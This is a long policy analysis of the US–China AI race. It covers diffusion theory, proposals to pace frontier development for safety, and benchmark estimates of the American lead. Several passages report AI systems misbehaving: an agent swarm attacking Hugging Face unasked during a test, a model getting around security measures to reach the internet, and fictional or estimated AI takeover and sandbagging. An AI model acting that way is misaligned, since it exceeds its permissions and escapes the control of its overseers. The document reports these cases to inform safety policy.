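How much this risk matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the mid-2030s will be too late to affect the outcome Anthropic cares about. Ding expects AI to take a decade or more to change national power, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. By then, China might no longer need American chips because of the controls.

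### What can be checked now

Some of Anthropic's premises can be checked now. Analysts can estimate chip production, and executives at top Chinese laboratories have complained that a shortage of compute holds them back. But nobody outside the companies has the data to measure how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation.

Other claims are forecasts, including the arrival date of transformative AI, China's continued failure to make advanced chips, and the deployment of new AI capabilities by armies within weeks. Ding disputes the last, pointing out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces. He also notes that in January 2025 Amodei was predicting transformative AI for 2026 or 2027. That forecast has slipped by about a year in sixteen months, which doesn't refute it but is a reason for caution about a strategy that depends on the date.

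The 12 to 24 month lead is also a forecast, though evidence for or against it should appear before 2028. In the made-up example, blocking half of all copying raises the lead from six months to about nine within a year. If the United States closed the main loopholes and the real lead had not grown a year later, Anthropic's explanation of why Chinese laboratories keep up would probably be wrong.

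## The view that using AI matters more than being first

Some political scientists think a country gains lasting power from a technology like AI by putting it to use in thousands of firms, public services and military units. Because that can take decades, they doubt that a lead of even a year or two in building AI models would matter much.

### Leading sectors and diffusion

Ding, the political scientist who criticised Anthropic's paper, makes the fullest case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which covers three industrial revolutions. He argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that countries rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. A government that believes this will fund star inventors and try to stop their inventions from leaking abroad. In Ding's diffusion theory, the country that becomes the leading economic power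 is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology across its whole economy. (By diffusion he means adoption within a country, not the spread of a capability between countries.)

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) lists three features of a general-purpose technology: it can be improved a great deal, it has many different uses in many industries, and it works best when other technologies change along with it. Electricity and computers qualify, but screws do not, because every industry uses screws for the same job.

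Much of the delay occurs because other things have to change too. Early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Owners who merely swapped the engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new way of distributing power. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old procedures may be making the same mistake.

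Arithmetic shows why Ding cares more about users than producers. Suppose the industry that makes a new technology is 5 per cent of the economy and its productivity grows by 10 per cent a year. That adds half a percentage point to national growth. The other 95 per cent can add as much if using the technology raises its productivity by just over half a per cent a year.

### Japan and the computer

In the late twentieth century, Japan was ahead in semiconductors and consumer electronics, its government actively supported both, and many American commentators expected it to overtake the United States. If leading-sector theory were right, these industries should have driven growth in the rest of the economy. Instead, Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

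Ding's explanation, in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, is that Japan had learned to make information technology but not to use it well. He points to total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Japan's productivity grew as fast as America's in the industries that made computers and communications equipment, but far more slowly in those that relied heavily on information technology.

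Ding thinks skills largely explain the difference. Using a technology throughout an economy takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a particular bank, hospital or factory. Ding and Dafoe note that American universities met the demand for computing skills better than those of rival countries. Disciplines such as computer science also help turn practical lessons from one industry into standard methods for others.

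The Japanese case is suggestive, but Japan's property and stock-market bubble burst around 1990, and the slump that followed probably hurt shops and banks more than electronics exporters. That could account for some of the difference between the two groups of industries. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample for predicting a fourth.

### Money and organisation in armed forces

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) uses a related idea, adoption-capacity theory, to explain who gains from military innovations. To adopt one, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and armed forces able to change how they recruit, train and operate. An expensive weapon that fits easily into existing forces will soon spread to other rich states, while poorer ones look for substitutes such as alliances. If an innovation requires deep reorganisation, even rich states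 may fail to adopt it, and those that succeed keep their advantage for longer.

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but an army can use models without training one, and cheap open models lower the cost further. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that most armed forces are likely to find organisational change harder than paying for AI. A navy with slightly older models could beat one with better models if its officers had learned which decisions to rely on their models for.

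Ding and Dafoe use the history of electricity to apply diffusion theory to war. Inventors had working dynamos by 1871 and steam turbine generators by 1884, but armed forces took decades to adopt wireless telegraphy, searchlights, electric submarine propulsion and electric aiming of guns. Electricity also made factories more productive, which let countries produce more weapons of every kind.

Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures, such as interfering with enemy radio, in combat in 1904. But it had too few electrical firms and engineers to exploit electricity as fully as Britain did, and its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Some earlier writers had expected general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps quickly, because private companies develop them and they are fairly cheap to acquire. Ding and Dafoe reply that laggards may never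 catch up if they lack the civilian industry to draw on. They think a country can gain a lasting advantage through the breadth of its industry and skills.

### Adoption in the United States and China

China's leaders appear to have chosen a strategy close to Ding's theory. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) described China as running several races at once instead of a single race to human-level AI. Chinese companies are trying to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and build AI into physical products such as cars and robots.

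Chan attributes this partly to necessity, because Chinese companies have less compute and capital than American ones. But China has not given up on the frontier. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building human-level AI, and according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Zhipu's founder told employees in a July memo that this remained the company's mission.

The Chinese government's 2025 "AI+" plan calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Rhodium Group considers these targets vague and hard to measure.

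The best available comparison of actual use favours the United States. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 per cent of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, which ranks the United States only 21st in the world. Microsoft's estimate for China was 16.4 per cent, according to Forsal.pl's *Is AI deepening the divide between the rich North and the poor South?*, a Polish news report. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reported earlier Microsoft estimates of 26.3 per cent for the United States and 15.4 per cent for China, so the gap grew from about 11 percentage points to 15. IT Home's *Microsoft report: global AI adoption reaches 18.8 per cent* (2026) reported that the American figure had reached 33.0 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. China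 has roughly four times as many people of working age, so it probably still has more users in total.

The Chinese figure is uncertain, however. Microsoft estimates it from anonymised data on the use of its own software, adjusting for the devices it cannot see. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China, and Forsal.pl reports that official Chinese statistics are much higher. The method also counts someone who visited a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

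Even a perfect count of users would test Ding's theory only roughly, because the theory is about productivity. The United Arab Emirates tops Microsoft's ranking at 70.1 per cent, but that is weak evidence that its firms have reorganised their work around AI.

Evidence from factories looks better for China. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that China may already be years ahead in deployment. They point out that it uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. They also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. But many robots and automated cranes use older technology that doesn't rely on large language models, so China's success in deploying machines is only indirect evidence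 that it will be good at deploying AI.

Humanoid robots are closer to current technology. Chan reports that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, made more than 5,000 in 2025 and that Chinese carmakers are testing them on assembly lines. He thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but may struggle to manufacture on the same scale. Rhodium Group adds that China dominates the supply of magnets and batteries, so it could hold back American robots by restricting exports.

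Klaassen and McDonald cite Ding in support, but he reached a different conclusion about who was ahead. In his book, he judged the United States better placed to spread AI skills through its economy. He told China Leadership Monitor that the Communist Party's top-down methods work for high-speed rail but are much less effective for a technology that small and medium-sized businesses must choose to adopt. The Soviet Union also produced important inventions but lacked the markets to spread them.

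### Capabilities that work at once

The history of electricity may be a poor guide to the most dangerous uses of AI, because some of them need very little adoption. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws that the software's makers don't know about and exploit them without human help. An intelligence agency could give a few dozen hackers access to such a model and begin using it within weeks, without retraining a workforce.

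Horowitz's theory helps explain why. An attack of this kind costs little once the model exists, and the agency barely has to reorganise. Defence is slower because every organisation running the faulty software has to install the fix. An attacker with a short lead may therefore use that lead before most defenders have installed the fix, even if the defenders have equally good models.

Rhodium Group expects China to have a model as capable as Mythos within months of its introduction. That would limit how long the United States could have the capability alone, but some gains would outlast the lead. A country keeps the designs it steals, and its hackers may remain undetected in networks they have entered. It is less clear that a few months of superior hacking could change the balance of power between two large countries, especially if the victim retaliated by other means.

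AI research is another possible exception. AI laboratories have begun using their models to speed up work on the next ones, whereas electric motors could not design better motors. The workers who need to adopt AI for this are few, highly skilled and employed by the companies that make it. If the gains are large, they could arrive long before most of the economy has changed.

AI might also speed up adoption elsewhere by rewriting old software, training staff and planning new ways of working. Programmers have adopted it quickly. Microsoft reports that the monthly number of code contributions involving AI agents on GitHub, its code-sharing site, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more useful software. But programming is an easy case, because programmers already have the skills and can change their tools without rebuilding anything.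 Factories and hospitals have to change buildings, machines and legal responsibilities, and a better model may not speed that up much.

### What the view implies for racing

If Ding is right about how long adoption takes, a country that gives up safeguards to get a model a few months earlier gains little. Suppose Country A gets a new generation of models six months before Country B, but takes 20 years to put it to use throughout its economy, while Country B takes 15. If each country proceeds at a steady pace, Country B overtakes Country A two years after Country A starts. If the head start were two years, Country B would still overtake Country A after eight years.

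But if AI made adoption ten times faster in both countries, Country A would need two years and Country B eighteen months. With its original six-month lead, Country A would stay ahead until both finished. The main dispute is therefore over the speed of adoption, and programmers' experience is too narrow to settle it.

Supporters of this view disagree about policy. Ding regards American controls on AI chips as leading-sector thinking and wants the government to concentrate on getting AI into ordinary businesses. Chan would keep the controls but put most of the effort into energy supply, American open models and compute for university researchers. The controls may slow adoption more than Ding's criticism suggests, because a country needs chips both to train models and to run them for its firms.

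Klaassen and McDonald also argue against haste because people who think AI is unsafe will resist using it at work. They therefore see independent testing and protection for workers as conditions for wide adoption. If rushing caused a serious accident, a country could lose more from reduced use of AI than it gained by being early.

This view and the lock-in view could both be right if a lead mattered most for a few capabilities that small groups can use immediately, while growth and most military strength depended on slow changes across the economy. A government would then have reason to guard its best hacking models closely and still spend most of its money on skills and adoption. Both could also be right if the lead became so wide that rivals could not build, buy or copy a model good enough for important jobs, and so had nothing adequate to adopt. Anthropic itself doesn't treat leading at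 the frontier as enough, since its bad scenario for 2028 has China gaining ground partly by adopting AI faster than the United States.

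## The view that a short lead should be spent on safety

A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals could spend three of those months testing and securing its next model and still be ahead. People who favour this mostly fear that companies will lose control of very capable models, or that criminals and hostile states will misuse them. They value a lead because it lets a careful developer slow down without being overtaken by a careless one.

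### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the tradeoff between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the theoretical paper that Ding cited against Anthropic. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its final score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI is unsafe, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

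Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only if its level of safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, where s is the leader's level of safety, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first. The highest level of safety the leader can afford is therefore:

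s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

For example, if full precautions take twelve months and the lead is six months, Δ is 0.5. When the enmity, e, is 1, the leader can take only half the precautions and still win, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so when e is 0.5, the leader can take all the precautions and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger tends to rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But their model leaves out copying and assumes the race has a single finish line.

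Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a "healthy lead" over China. In his view, a two-year lead would leave room for safety work at the most dangerous stage, while a two-month lead would not.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a fictional American company that is only a couple of months ahead of its Chinese rival when it finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In one of the two endings, the company goes back to an older model and builds a safer successor whose reasoning people can read. The US government keeps the company ahead by giving it the computing power of its American competitors.

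Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorted plans by the time available in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He thought a strong international agreement might provide about ten years, and a determined American government one to three. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. If its managers weren't interested, a few worried employees would have almost no extra time.

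### Three proposals from 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about AI systems that do AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace that research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the request could cover many different policies.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options. The US government would impose them, and outside auditors working inside the companies would check compliance.

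1. A temporary pause. Companies could use their chips only to run models for customers, which would leave nothing for training.
2. Fixed shares of compute. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. They would publish the safety research, including most of the code, so a company that used this share to improve its models would be helping its competitors too.
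3. A limit on which models can do AI research. A company could use a model for this only if it had finished training the model perhaps nine months earlier.
4. A cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work causes a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

The group thinks the fourth option would be best if a government ran it well. It would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. But it would take the longest to prepare, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of compute would be harder to abuse, but most of the extra time they provide comes early, while models are less capable. The group would rather have it later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

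Its trigger for serious pacing is a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but all want to start with moderate trials.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time to slow down had already come. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

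His plan starts with outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Such an agreement would need an exemption from competition law, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China, starting with something as narrow as a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons.

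In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a federal law but rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The law would let the government block unsafe models and require companies to meet safety thresholds before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

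Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It is moving more than 100 of its technical staff to safety and security work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

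The length of the wait makes a big difference. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would have it doing research with the previous model about 15 per cent of the time. A 90-day wait would keep its research about one model behind, and the nine-month wait in the AI Futures Project's third option would keep it three behind.

IFP wants the government to work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them, but it would not slow anything yet. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work, such as safety research, strengthening society's defences, or running models for customers and developing new uses for them. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

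People who disagree about the future could support this approach, because those who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development can expect the thresholds to have little effect. IFP also wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation now, to give the United States more time if it needs to slow down later. Anthropic's measures for locking in a lead would serve the same purpose.

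### What the extra months could buy

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to use the time to align models with human values, test them, study what happens inside them (interpretability), and run AI companies more carefully. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The United States probably can't get two years for safety work by itself. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need only about a year to catch up, a figure Gan also uses. Getting two years would require a wider lead or a slowdown by China as well.

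Security may be the most dependable use of a few months, because engineers already know how to do much of the work. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot yet keep out hackers working for a powerful state. If a company rushes to build a superhuman model, China could steal it soon afterwards. Security work therefore uses up some of the lead but can also protect it. Anthropic reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number does not measure how serious they were.

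The effect of extra alignment research is much harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI goes from Automated Coder to beating top experts at almost every mental task in 18 months. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 per cent at full speed. It falls to around 40 per cent with a cap on risk based on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and the United States stays ahead of China.

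The group chose these figures as an illustration, based on judgement rather than experiment. Even if they are right, a 40 per cent chance of permanently losing control is enormous. The group itself points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The group converts the 40 per cent into a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the total risk reaches 40 per cent in about 17 months, and would reach about 60 per cent if the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months. A longer slowdown would therefore need a lower monthly limit; otherwise, companies could take more time and still run more risk.

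Some critics think a slowdown of this length would be too short. If alignment needs ten years of research, an extra year may only postpone a disaster. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's plan but complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes powerful AI can be built safely.

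Extra time is easier to use when the danger is misuse. Like Pilz and colleagues, Helen Toner of Georgetown University argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for preparing defences before dangerous capabilities spread. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. If a new model could help people design viruses, a government might use the buffer to improve screening of DNA orders and detection of outbreaks. For this, the leader must be ahead of the developers who would make the capability widely available, but it does not have to slow down.

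Slowing down can shorten the buffer, because defenders can't practise with a capability while the leader is delaying it. Suppose the leader would have a dangerous capability in January and a follower would publish a model with it in July. If the leader spends four months on safety first, it gets the capability in May, and defenders have two months to work with the leader's model instead of six. They still have until July for preparations that don't need the model, and may have longer if the follower is slower because it has less to copy.

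### Whether the time would go to safety

A single company that slows down may lose its place to a domestic rival. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a substantial delay. The day before he announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around security measures to reach the internet. But voluntary delays depend on every leading company continuing to cooperate, which is a good reason for Amodei and the AI Futures Project to want rules that bind all of them.

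Such rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply, and questions the independence of the evaluators. Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and stands to gain from a share sale. Applying the rules only to the largest developers and having the government pay the evaluators would answer part of this objection. Evaluators would still need access to what they are judging, and thezvi reports that companies have given them less than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

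A country could also slow down because it overestimates its lead. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. The AI Futures Project wants government-backed testers to examine companies' unreleased models, and thinks they could probably catch companies that deliberately made their models perform badly. The United States can't test China's unreleased models in the same way, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to follow foreign AI development more closely.

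The AI Futures Project replies that American companies could speed up again if China came close to dominance. That depends on noticing China's progress in time. If the lead turned out to be four months instead of eight, a three-month training run would leave little time for delay.

Slowing down could hold back safety research if researchers need to study the newest models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he considers this a good reason to slow down now. Anthropic's 14-day wait fits this argument because it restricts using a new model to improve future models but still lets safety researchers study it.

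The AI Futures Project's rule on publishing safety research might lead companies to keep their best code and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their real models. The group would therefore let auditors approve exceptions and start the safety share of compute at about 5 per cent.

Governments may also prefer to use a lead to gain power. Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* how Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. A government that expects the winner to gain control over everyone else has little reason to give up months of its lead, and it might use the time to break into foreign networks instead.

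The New Indian Express describes a recent mathematical model of a two-player AI race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting the follower's chip supply does not have the same effect. The newspaper therefore criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information with China about AI accidents.

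Chip controls could give the leader more time, even if they don't change what the follower wants. But evidence of danger might persuade both governments to slow down. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If both governments feared losing control of AI, a short lead would be more useful for safety, because each would have less to gain from overtaking the other.

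## How large the American lead is

Anyone who wants to use the American lead to work on safety needs to know how long it is. By the most careful measurements, the best Chinese models were roughly five to eight months behind the best publicly released American ones for most of 2026. People also described the gap that year as 3 per cent, 2.7 per cent or almost nothing. These estimates differ mostly because they used different tests, models and units.

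### The main estimates

Epoch AI estimates the average American lead at 7 months by comparing the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. The comparison covers models released up to December 2025.

CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and put it about eight months behind. The method comes from exam design. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

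P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The ECI uses a similar formula but also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability.

CAISI found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. They also score similarly on Epoch AI's ECI, at 149.2 for V4 and 150 for GPT-5. V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4. Kimi K2.6 scores almost two points higher than V4, a gap equal to about a month and a half of American progress. The American lead that spring was therefore probably closer to six or seven months. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 implies a lead of six months.

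Less formal estimates are similar. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months. Epoch AI gives four months for 2026, but for the gap between open and closed models rather than between China and the United States.

### How the matching model changes the answer

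All these figures measure the lead as a backward-looking gap in months. Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts must decide which American model counts as the match.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scores 157.3 in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September. That puts it between GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.2 and came out on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6 and came out on 5 March. The gap is therefore between 4.4 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, and 5.3 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex.

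Another method is to draw a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out, all of them American. Epoch AI's line rises by 14 points a year and reached K3's score around 10 February, which makes the gap 5.1 months. A line reduces the effect of odd release dates but also hides sudden changes of pace. scaling01, who prefers this method, fitted a separate line to each country's models in July and got 6.1 months. K3 was better than earlier Chinese models had led people to expect, and a trend line barely reflects that.

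The choice of comparison matters more for Kimi K2.6, which is 5.0 to 6.4 months behind when measured against the neighbouring American models and 7.6 months behind when measured against Epoch AI's line. The estimates differ because the American record had risen more slowly than usual in the autumn of 2025.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The bottom of that range is 7.3 months behind the line and the top is 3.1 months behind, so a result of "five months" for one model could easily be off by two months.

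The gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day the follower releases a new model, and then it grows until the next release. K3 was still the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data on 1 September, and by then it was 6.7 months behind the line. Journalists tend to measure the gap just after an impressive Chinese release, when it is smallest.

### The forward-looking gap

The forward-looking gap for a recent American model is a forecast of how long China will take to match it. scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would score 161 on the ECI, and extended the Chinese trend line until it reached that score in March 2027. The forecast gap was 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14. It fell to a little under nine months when scaling01 used only the trends of Moonshot or Z.ai, which were improving faster than other Chinese developers.

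The forecast was longer than the backward-looking gap partly because Mythos was a bigger jump than usual. It was about a point and a half above Epoch AI's trend line at release, and a follower improving at a steady rate takes longer to match a larger jump.

For older American models, the wait is already over and can be measured. The table uses the scores in Epoch AI's September data.

| American model | Release | First Chinese model with at least the same score | Release | Months |
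|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.3 |

Chinese developers took an average of 6.5 months to match ten record-setting American models released since September 2024. Small differences in score can greatly change the measured lag behind an individual model. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell 0.6 points short of o3 in December 2025, and if it had scored slightly higher, the lag behind o3 would have been 7.5 months instead of 9.4.

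The average is also slightly too low, because it leaves out American models that no Chinese model had matched yet. GPT-5.4 Pro had been out for almost six months by 1 September and was still unmatched.

### How 2.7 per cent and seven months can both be right

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the American lead at 2.7 per cent, based on ratings from Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. According to Axios, the report suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American lead.

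Arena turns people's votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In the second week of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525, and the highest-rated Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1,488, according to IT Home's *Arena publishes new weekly AI model rankings* (2026). With a difference of 37 points, voters would be expected to prefer Argon's answer to K3's about 55 times in 100.

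The percentage is not meaningful, because the zero point of Elo ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.5 per cent.

The same ranking can also be used to measure the lead in months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a rating of 1,504 and was still ahead of K3, which came out more than five months later. Measured in time, the American lead of 2.5 per cent is therefore at least five months.

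Votes also understate differences in ability. Opus 4.6 tied with Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 came out four months later and scores 7.5 points higher on the ECI, a gap equal to about half a year of American progress. Many voters ask questions that both models can answer well, so they choose by style. IT Home notes that the ratings reflect preference rather than absolute ability.

A different problem is that tests with a maximum score understate the gap between models when both score near the maximum. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as good. On a hard task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that V4 solves 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6 per cent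 of the time, a gap of less than 5 points, even though the difference in ability is the same.

CAISI's results show the same pattern. On one set of competition maths problems, V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

### Differences between fields

Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding, especially agentic coding, in which a model works through a long task by writing files and running programs. In ChinaTalk's view, this is also where Chinese laboratories have learned most from American models. K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, according to scaling01, and its web pages beat every other model's in a public vote.

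K3 was much weaker at mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is probably also narrower than Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Sol, according to Interconnects.

The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is similarly uneven, according to scores in IT Home's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 goes live* (2026). It came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, with 67 per cent. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, it scored 37 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. On scientific research tasks, it scored 34 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

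*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 performs about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The index covers only cybersecurity, though Tom's Hardware presents the result as a general difference in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

A government worried about hacking should therefore pay more attention to the cyber figure than to an overall score. Coding may matter most for automated AI research, and a lead in coding may be shorter than the average lead.

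### Which way the measurements err

A follower that tunes its models to well-known tests more than the leader does will look closer than it is. DeepSeek's report put V4 level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some private. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model correctly.

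The two sets of tests also covered different skills, so those six months don't measure tuning alone. American companies also tune their models. Interconnects considers the scores that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 genuine.

Moonshot's results for K3 show how much the choice of tests can matter. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but 24 of the 35 involved images or agentic tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

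Release dates understate the American lead when American companies keep their models internal for longer than Chinese companies do. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month figure, which would make the lead about nine months. The two months are the author's personal estimate. It is plausible, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos for six weeks before its launch, but Chinese laboratories also take some time to release a finished model, and only the difference should count. scaling01 suggests that more thorough American safety testing could account for about a month.

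The correction applies only to the model that the follower has matched, even if an American laboratory now has a better one. Mythos had no effect on K3's backward-looking gap because K3 was not yet as good as Mythos. But a stronger unreleased model does increase the capability gap, and it will lengthen the forward-looking gap. If American companies hold models back for longer, China could appear to be catching up in public rankings even while the real lead grows.

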